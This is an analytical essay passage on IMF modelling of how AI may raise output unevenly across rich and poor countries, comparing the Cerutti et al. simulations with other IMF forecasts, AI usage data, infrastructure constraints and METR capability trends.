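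Cerutti and colleagues argue that, besides making reforms, poor countries might catch up by leapfrogging, which means adopting a new technology without first building the older systems that rich countries relied on. Their main example is M-Pesa, a Kenyan service that lets people send money, save and borrow by mobile phone. It spread quickly among people who had never had a bank branch nearby, and its success encouraged better mobile networks and many new technology firms. They also point to DeepSeek's low-cost models.

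M-Pesa is good evidence that weak institutions don't always prevent rapid adoption, and that adoption can improve infrastructure. In the equation, causation runs only from preparedness to gains. Still, M-Pesa met one specific need, and the productivity gains in the model would require firms across the economy to change how they work. Cheaper models such as DeepSeek's make the limited-access scenario less likely, but they can't raise the baseline gains of poor countries, because the baseline already assumes full access.

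### Inflation, exchange rates and capital flows

In the simulations, AI raises inflation modestly at first. Households and firms expect higher incomes, so they spend and invest more before the economy can produce much more, and central banks tighten policy slightly. Later, higher productivity and the new capital increase supply more than demand, and inflation falls. The early rise depends on people anticipating the gains. Cerutti and colleagues cite research from the Bank for International Settlements in which AI can lower inflation from the start if people don't expect it to make them richer. They add that job losses, which GIMF leaves out, could also dampen the initial rise.

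The exchange-rate result is contrary to the Balassa–Samuelson effect, a textbook pattern. Normally, productivity grows fastest in tradable industries such as manufacturing. Wages rise there, and other employers have to match them to keep their staff. A barber who is no more productive than before must then charge more for a haircut. The country becomes more expensive relative to others, which economists call a real appreciation of its currency.

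Cerutti and colleagues find that AI leads to a modest real depreciation of the dollar, mostly against the currencies of emerging markets and low-income countries. Large productivity gains in American schools, hospitals and other non-tradable services make those services cheaper. Wages still rise throughout the economy, so exporters face higher labour costs and need a weaker dollar to stay competitive.

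The paper's inputs suggest that this explanation is incomplete. In the high case, they imply productivity gains of about 4.4 percent in the American non-tradable sector and 4.2 percent in the two trading sectors combined, compared with about 1.4 and 0.9 percent in low-income countries. The tilt towards non-tradables is therefore larger in low-income countries, so by the textbook logic their currencies should be the ones to weaken.

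A more likely reason for the dollar's fall is that American output of all kinds rises more, and the United States has to cut its prices to sell the extra output abroad. The price cuts have to be large because buyers in GIMF switch only partly between regions when prices change. For AI-intensive products, a 1 percent fall in one region's relative price raises its sales relative to other regions by only about 0.6 percent.

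Because the dollar weakens, the output figures that Cerutti and colleagues report also slightly exaggerate how far living standards diverge; they don't report real incomes. Poor countries can buy more American goods with what they earn, so their real incomes should rise somewhat more than their output, and American real incomes somewhat less than American output.

In the 2025 simulations, AI moderately improves the current accounts of advanced economies, which measure trade and income flows with other countries, so on balance these economies lend more to the rest of the world. The investment boom increases their need to borrow from abroad, but their weaker currencies raise net exports by more. Cazzaniga and colleagues had raised the possibility that AI could instead draw capital from poorer economies into richer ones.

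In the IMF's External Sector Report, Allen, Caruso Bloeck and colleagues (2026) later modelled an AI boom led by the United States alongside a rise in government borrowing. The AI boom again weakens the dollar, but this time the American current account deficit widens, while the boom improves the current accounts of other regions. Allen and colleagues looked three to five years ahead at a boom driven partly by American demand, whereas Cerutti and colleagues gave every region a productivity gain and looked ten years ahead. Capital could plausibly flow into the United States during an investment boom and out later. The direction of these flows is much less certain than the direction of the output gains.

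### What the model leaves out

Cerutti and colleagues describe their results as scenarios, not forecasts, and list several omissions. They don't estimate how much each omission matters, so the directions suggested here are mostly inferences.

GIMF has no unemployment, so output would rise more slowly than the simulations suggest if AI displaces workers who take years to find other jobs. Rich countries have more exposed jobs, so this could narrow the gap between them and poor countries. But *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) warns that developing countries may feel AI's disruption sooner than its productivity benefits. It also finds that workers there do far fewer non-routine analytical tasks than standard exposure measures assume, even in occupations classed as exposed. The IMF's productivity gains for poor countries would then be too high even before accounting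 for unemployment.

The paper also does not examine inequality within countries. This probably matters less for total output than for how to interpret the figures, since a gain of 2.7 percent could go mainly to business owners and leave many workers no better off. The effect on demand is harder to guess, because richer households tend to save more, which would hold back spending at first but could finance more investment.

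The simulations include the cost of investing quickly, but not the difficulty firms have in reorganising around a new technology. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that productivity can fall at first, as it did with electricity. Adding such a slump would lower the ten-year gains in every region, most of all where firms find it hardest to change. It would delay the gains more than remove them, so it would reduce them less over a longer horizon.

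The absence of foreign ownership matters most for the comparison between rich and poor countries. In GIMF, all profits stay in the region where firms earn them. But a bank or call centre that uses AI in a low-income country may belong to a foreign company. Some of its profits would then leave the country, and national income would rise by less than output. Foreign owners can also bring capital and expertise that local firms lack, which would raise output above the IMF's figure. However, Filippucci and colleagues, whose model also leaves out this possibility, point out that automation may lead multinationals to move services such as customer support back to their home countries, which would take work away from poorer ones.

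## How the estimates compare with IMF forecasts and evidence on AI use

IMF economists and officials have given several other figures for AI's effect on world growth, and two of them are about half a percentage point a year. In Cerutti and colleagues' high case, world output is 2.4 percent higher after five years, or just under half a point a year. These figures don't come from the same simulation, so their similarity doesn't necessarily confirm the estimate.

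### Half a point a year

*Market Developments and the Impact of AI on Energy Demand* (Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that AI could add 0.5 percentage points a year to world growth between 2025 and 2030. The paper, a special feature of the April 2025 World Economic Outlook, used IMF-ENV, a multi-country model that tracks electricity generation and emissions. The researchers represented AI by raising total factor productivity in the information technology industries of China, Europe and the United States enough to match forecasts that data centres' electricity demand will grow by 10 to 22 percent a year, depending on the region.

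In the simulations by Cerutti and colleagues, the gains start with firms that use AI, such as a bank that processes loans with fewer staff, while in IMF-ENV they start with firms that supply it. Low-income countries get no productivity gain of their own in the IMF-ENV exercise, so it can't show how much they would gain from adopting AI. The two world figures are probably close by coincidence, and they aren't fully independent because Giovanni Melina co-led the special feature and co-wrote the working paper.

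Electricity demand is also an odd measure of productivity. If developers halved the power needed to run the same AI, the method would imply a smaller economic gain, even though cheaper AI should help its users. Bogmans and colleagues acknowledge that efficient models such as DeepSeek's make the power forecasts uncertain, but they don't discuss how this affects the growth estimate.

The October 2025 World Economic Outlook again used GIMF, the model in the working paper. Its first chapter, the IMF's *A New Global Economic Landscape Slowly Takes Shape* (2025), includes a box by Jared Bebee, Dirk Muir and Rafael Portillo on risks to the forecast. One of their scenarios combines lower tariffs, less uncertainty about trade policy and larger benefits from AI. The AI part consists of extra investment in equipment and software, mainly in the United States and China, and a rise in world TFP of about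 0.8 percent over ten years. That rise is much closer to the low case in Cerutti and colleagues' paper than to their high case of 2.4 percent.

In the box's estimates, AI raises world output by 0.3 percent in 2026 and by 1.4 percent in the long term, defined as at least 50 years ahead. Much of the early gain must come from investment, because productivity has barely started to rise by 2026. The 0.3 percent is not a yearly rate, so multiplying it by ten would not give the gain over a decade.

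The box shows results for the United States, the euro area, China and the world, but not for low-income countries. Including them would not have made the box a separate test of the gap, because Bebee, Muir and Portillo based the differences between countries on the working paper.

The IMF's *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026), the first chapter of the April 2026 edition, puts the possible boost at up to 0.3 points in the near term and 0.1 to 0.8 points in the medium term. It cites the October 2025 box for both estimates, but the box contains only the near-term one. The medium-term range dates from April 2024. The 0.8 that appears in the box is the rise in TFP over a decade, or less than 0.1 points a year.

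In the most recent figure, the IMF's managing director, Georgieva (2026), wrote in October in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade. That would leave output about 5 percent higher, more than Cerutti and colleagues find in their high case. Her figure is near the middle of the 2024 range and is better read as a round summary of that range than as a new estimate.

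| Source | Effect on the world economy | Period | Total rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 World Economic Outlook | 0.1–0.8 points a year | 10 years | Roughly 1–8% |
| Cerutti and colleagues | 0.1–0.4 points a year | 10 years | 1.3% to nearly 4% |
| Bogmans and colleagues | 0.5 points a year | 2025–30 | About 2.5% |
| October 2025 World Economic Outlook | 0.3% in 2026, then a slow rise | At least 50 years | 1.4% |
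| Georgieva | About 0.5 points a year | 10 years | About 5% |

### What the forecasts leave out

The IMF's central projection, the April 2026 reference forecast, includes none of these gains because it leaves out direct effects of AI on productivity. The IMF notes that adoption is still modest in many industries. World growth in that forecast averages 3.1 percent a year in 2028–31, compared with 3.7 percent in 2000–19. Adding the 0.1 to 0.4 points from the working paper would bring it to between 3.2 and 3.5 percent. Adding Georgieva's half a point would bring it to 3.6 percent, still slightly below the 2000–19 average.

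Adding the working paper's full American gain to the IMF forecast would probably give too high a figure for the United States. The forecast already includes spending on data centres and unusually strong productivity growth, which the IMF expects to fade. If AI is responsible for some of that strength, the sum would count part of the gain twice. AI can't explain all of it, because productivity growth has been above trend since 2020, before generative AI was in wide use.

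The difference in AI's estimated effect on growth in rich and poor countries is small compared with the difference in their forecast growth rates. The IMF forecasts 2026 growth of 4.8 percent in low-income developing countries, a much broader group than the eight in the 2025 model, and 1.8 percent in advanced economies. In the high case of Cerutti and colleagues, AI adds about 0.5 percentage points a year to American growth and 0.3 points to growth in low-income countries. Total output would therefore still grow much faster in poor countries than in rich ones. Their lead would be smaller for income per head, since a good part of it reflects faster population growth.

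Other shocks can outweigh the gains from AI. After war broke out in the Middle East in February 2026, the IMF cut its growth forecast for low-income energy importers by a total of 0.5 percentage points over 2026–27. That cut equals about two years of low-income countries' gains from AI in the high case, and more than five years of their gains in the low case.

### The investment boom

AI already affects the IMF's forecasts because companies are buying chips and building data centres, which raises output in the places that make or install the equipment. The working paper's gap between rich and poor countries is about what happens later, when firms across the economy use AI to produce more. Georgieva also distinguishes the present boost to demand, mainly in the United States and the Asian countries that supply hardware, from a possible future boost to supply.

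In July 2026, the IMF economist Petya Koeva Brooks told reporters that the AI investment boom had helped some countries more than the IMF had expected in April, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026). She added that the war was hurting most countries, while the boom was helping far fewer.

In its October World Economic Outlook, the IMF described "a split global economy", as quoted in IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026). Taiwan and South Korea supply 62 percent of net trade in AI computing hardware. China and the United States accounted for more than 75 percent of net imports of this hardware in 2025, and for 57 percent of the data centres built since 2024. The IMF expects Taiwan's economy to grow by 10.7 percent in 2026, and South Korea's growth to rise from 1.1 to 3.3 percent.

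This pattern does not match the divide between rich and poor countries. The IMF expects growth of 8.4 percent in Vietnam, which its staff classed as a low-income country in 2024, and 5.2 percent in Malaysia. It credits data centres and technology exports with helping several Southeast Asian economies, though not all of that growth is due to AI. It expects only 1.1 percent in the euro area, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). In the working paper's high case, the European Union and Switzerland gain more from AI than any emerging market does. Taiwan, which has gained the most from the boom, has no overall score on the AI Preparedness Index.

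A country can earn a great deal from selling AI equipment whether or not its own firms use AI well. Rapid growth in Taiwan therefore does not support the productivity gap that Cerutti and colleagues estimate, and slow growth in Europe is not evidence against it.

Most poor countries have no part in the hardware trade, and many import energy. They face higher import bills and weaker currencies without extra exports to make up for them. The IMF warns that these shocks could widen income gaps between countries, but for this group the immediate cause is mostly the price of oil and gas. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) gives the widely reported figure that 32 countries now account for 95 percent of world growth, compared with 54 in April. Both the war and AI contributed to that fall.

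The boom may not last, and the October forecast assumes that it will moderate. The IMF attributes the rise in AI hardware trade relative to world output more to higher prices than to larger volumes. Exporters would lose income quickly if those prices fell. In January the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) compared a possible gain of 0.3 percent in world output that year with a loss of 0.4 percent if AI share prices fell moderately and credit tightened.

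Poor countries could lose from a fall in AI shares without having gained much from the boom. In the October 2025 scenario that includes such a fall, the extra interest that companies pay over safe rates rises by one percentage point in emerging markets other than China, twice as much as in advanced economies. The scenario also includes other financial shocks, so these figures don't forecast the effect of an AI crash alone.

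### Evidence from AI use

Data on how people use AI give a more direct check on the working paper's assumptions. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), an IMF working paper published in July, uses five waves of the Anthropic Economic Index, from January 2025 to February 2026. In the index, Anthropic sorts conversations with its AI model, Claude, by the work tasks they involve.

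Fan and Nguyen estimate that AI currently saves working time worth $2.7 trillion a year, valued at the workers' wages, or 3.4 percent of GDP. The percentage presumably applies only to the countries in their data, because the two figures imply a combined GDP of about $79 trillion, while world GDP is more than $110 trillion.

The estimated labour savings, worth 3.4 percent of GDP, are surprisingly large. By the cost-saving logic behind Acemoglu's formula, they would raise productivity by about 3.4 percent. Cerutti and colleagues estimate that world productivity would rise by only 2.4 percent after ten years, even in their high case. If firms were already turning all the saved time into lower costs or extra output, the working paper's estimates would be far too low.

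Economy-wide statistics don't show a gain of that size. According to IANS, the October 2026 World Economic Outlook describes a gap between large productivity gains in studies of specific tasks and "relatively modest" effects in economy-wide data. This may be partly because saving an hour doesn't necessarily add an hour of output. An accountant who finishes a report early might spend the time checking the AI's work, doing something less valuable or going home. Fan and Nguyen call their figure an indicative measure of what the saved time would cost, which is a more modest claim than saying that productivity has risen.

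Their second measure, which is more directly relevant to the gap between rich and poor countries, is an index of how concentrated the value of AI use is in a few kinds of work. The index is close to 1.0 in developing economies, where nearly all the value comes from a small group of professionals. It averages 0.4 to 0.5 in high-income economies, and in many countries it is falling as use spreads to other occupations.

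The working paper assumes much broader gains in poor countries. Its inputs imply that only about 22 percent of the productivity gain in low-income countries comes from the AI-intensive sector, which includes finance and telecommunications. The rest comes from farming, manufacturing, construction, schools, hospitals and other activities. If only the AI-intensive sector gained, the high-case productivity shock for low-income countries would fall from about 1.2 percent to less than 0.3 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on AI spreading beyond the people who use it now. The lower figure is too pessimistic, though, because doctors, teachers and officials are also professionals and mostly work outside the AI-intensive sector.

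Data from a single company can't settle the matter, because Claude's users may differ from people who use other chatbots, and a change in Claude's market share could look like a change in how people use AI. The problem is probably worst in poor countries. If programmers there choose Claude while students and shopkeepers use a free chatbot or a Chinese model, the data would make AI use look more concentrated than it is. The gap between 1.0 and 0.4 is wide enough that some real difference seems likely, but its exact size is uncertain.

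Fan and Nguyen find that income and regulatory readiness predict how concentrated AI use is. This offers some support for including regulation in the preparedness index, though richer countries also tend to have better scores for regulation. They also find that AI use spreads more slowly across occupations in countries where English is not an official language. The working paper's equation has no term for language, so it could overestimate the gain for low-income countries. Of the eight in the model, only Nigeria and Cameroon have English as an official language. Better AI performance in other languages would reduce the problem.

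### Electricity, finance and knowledge from abroad

The equation also accounts poorly for the constraint of physical infrastructure. Georgieva, citing the AI Preparedness Index, puts the level of digital infrastructure in advanced economies at three times that in low-income countries, a larger gap than in overall preparedness. If digital infrastructure were the main obstacle and the United States also had three times the low-income level, the productivity shock in low-income countries would be about 20 percent of the American one instead of 27 percent.

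The preparedness index does not include electricity, so a country can score reasonably well on skills and regulation and still have too little reliable power for data centres or for firms that need to be online all day. The IMF now treats electricity as central. The April 2026 chapter lists gaps in energy and digital infrastructure, and the large numbers of workers in farming and mining, as obstacles to AI gains in low-income countries. The IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) plots countries' AI preparedness against their energy mix.

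In sub-Saharan Africa the problem is partly financial. Georgieva, citing a July 2026 IMF paper on the region, writes that attracting private money for AI infrastructure will require a better business climate and targeted subsidies and guarantees. Governments with high debts may struggle to pay for these. The working paper's enhanced-preparedness scenario raises a country's score without modelling the cost of the reforms, so the net benefit to poor countries would be smaller than the estimated increase in output.

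Like the IMF, the OECD's *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* expects AI to benefit rich countries more than poor ones. It also considers what poorer countries can learn from technology developed abroad, but concludes that their structural weaknesses will probably outweigh this benefit. Adding such learning to the IMF model might therefore narrow the estimated gap, but would probably not close it.

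### Does the calibration still fit?

AI has improved a great deal since researchers ran the experiments behind these estimates. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. On mostly software tasks, METR put the figure at about an hour in March 2025, just before Cerutti and colleagues published their paper. By November 2026 it had risen to 27 hours. METR used newer and harder tasks for the later figure, so the two are not exactly comparable.

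METR's results weaken one of the main arguments for a low benchmark, Acemoglu's point that the early experiments covered only easy tasks. Models that can do a day or more of skilled work have moved well beyond that. But METR's tasks have answers it can check, so the results are weaker evidence about work such as management or teaching.

Better AI would mainly change the benchmark in the working paper's equations, because exposure is only a relative measure. If the high benchmark doubled, the output gain would rise from 5.4 to about 11 percent in the United States and from 2.7 to about 5.4 percent in low-income countries. The American gain would still be twice as large, but AI would raise American output relative to low-income output by about 5 percent instead of 2.6 percent.

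Equal scaling is a strong assumption. AI agents that complete long software projects are most valuable where firms do a lot of this work, which favours rich countries and a few emerging ones. But more capable AI could also help where trained people are scarce, for example by giving a rural nurse access to specialist advice. The usage data suggest that the first effect is larger for now, because the value of AI in developing countries is still so concentrated among professionals.

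*Global economic and financial implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), a scenario-planning exercise, raises the possibility that AI could also speed up research. If it does, even a larger benchmark might not be enough, because a ten-year level effect would capture only part of the gain. Poor countries' share would depend heavily on how quickly they could adopt discoveries made elsewhere. Yosuke Kido worked on both this paper and the 2025 one.

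IMF officials have so far seen little effect from AI in the aggregate figures. Georgieva wrote on 15 October 2026 that AI had no apparent impact on the job market. Three days earlier, Kurtenbach reports, she had said at an event in Bangkok that some impact was already visible. Both statements can be true if AI changes hiring in some occupations before it changes total employment. IMF research on Asia and the Pacific, which Georgieva cites, found that employers' demand had fallen by about 10 percent in occupations highly exposed to AI.

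In Bangkok she also said that AI would eventually improve, downgrade or eliminate around 40 percent of jobs worldwide. That figure is the IMF's estimate of the share of jobs exposed to AI, which doesn't show how many jobs AI will change.

The modest aggregate effects are weak evidence against the working paper's estimates, because gains of the size it projects would be hard to see this early. In the low case, AI adds about 0.13 percentage points a year to world growth. Between April and October 2026, the IMF revised its estimate of world growth in 2025 by almost as much, from 3.4 to 3.5 percent.
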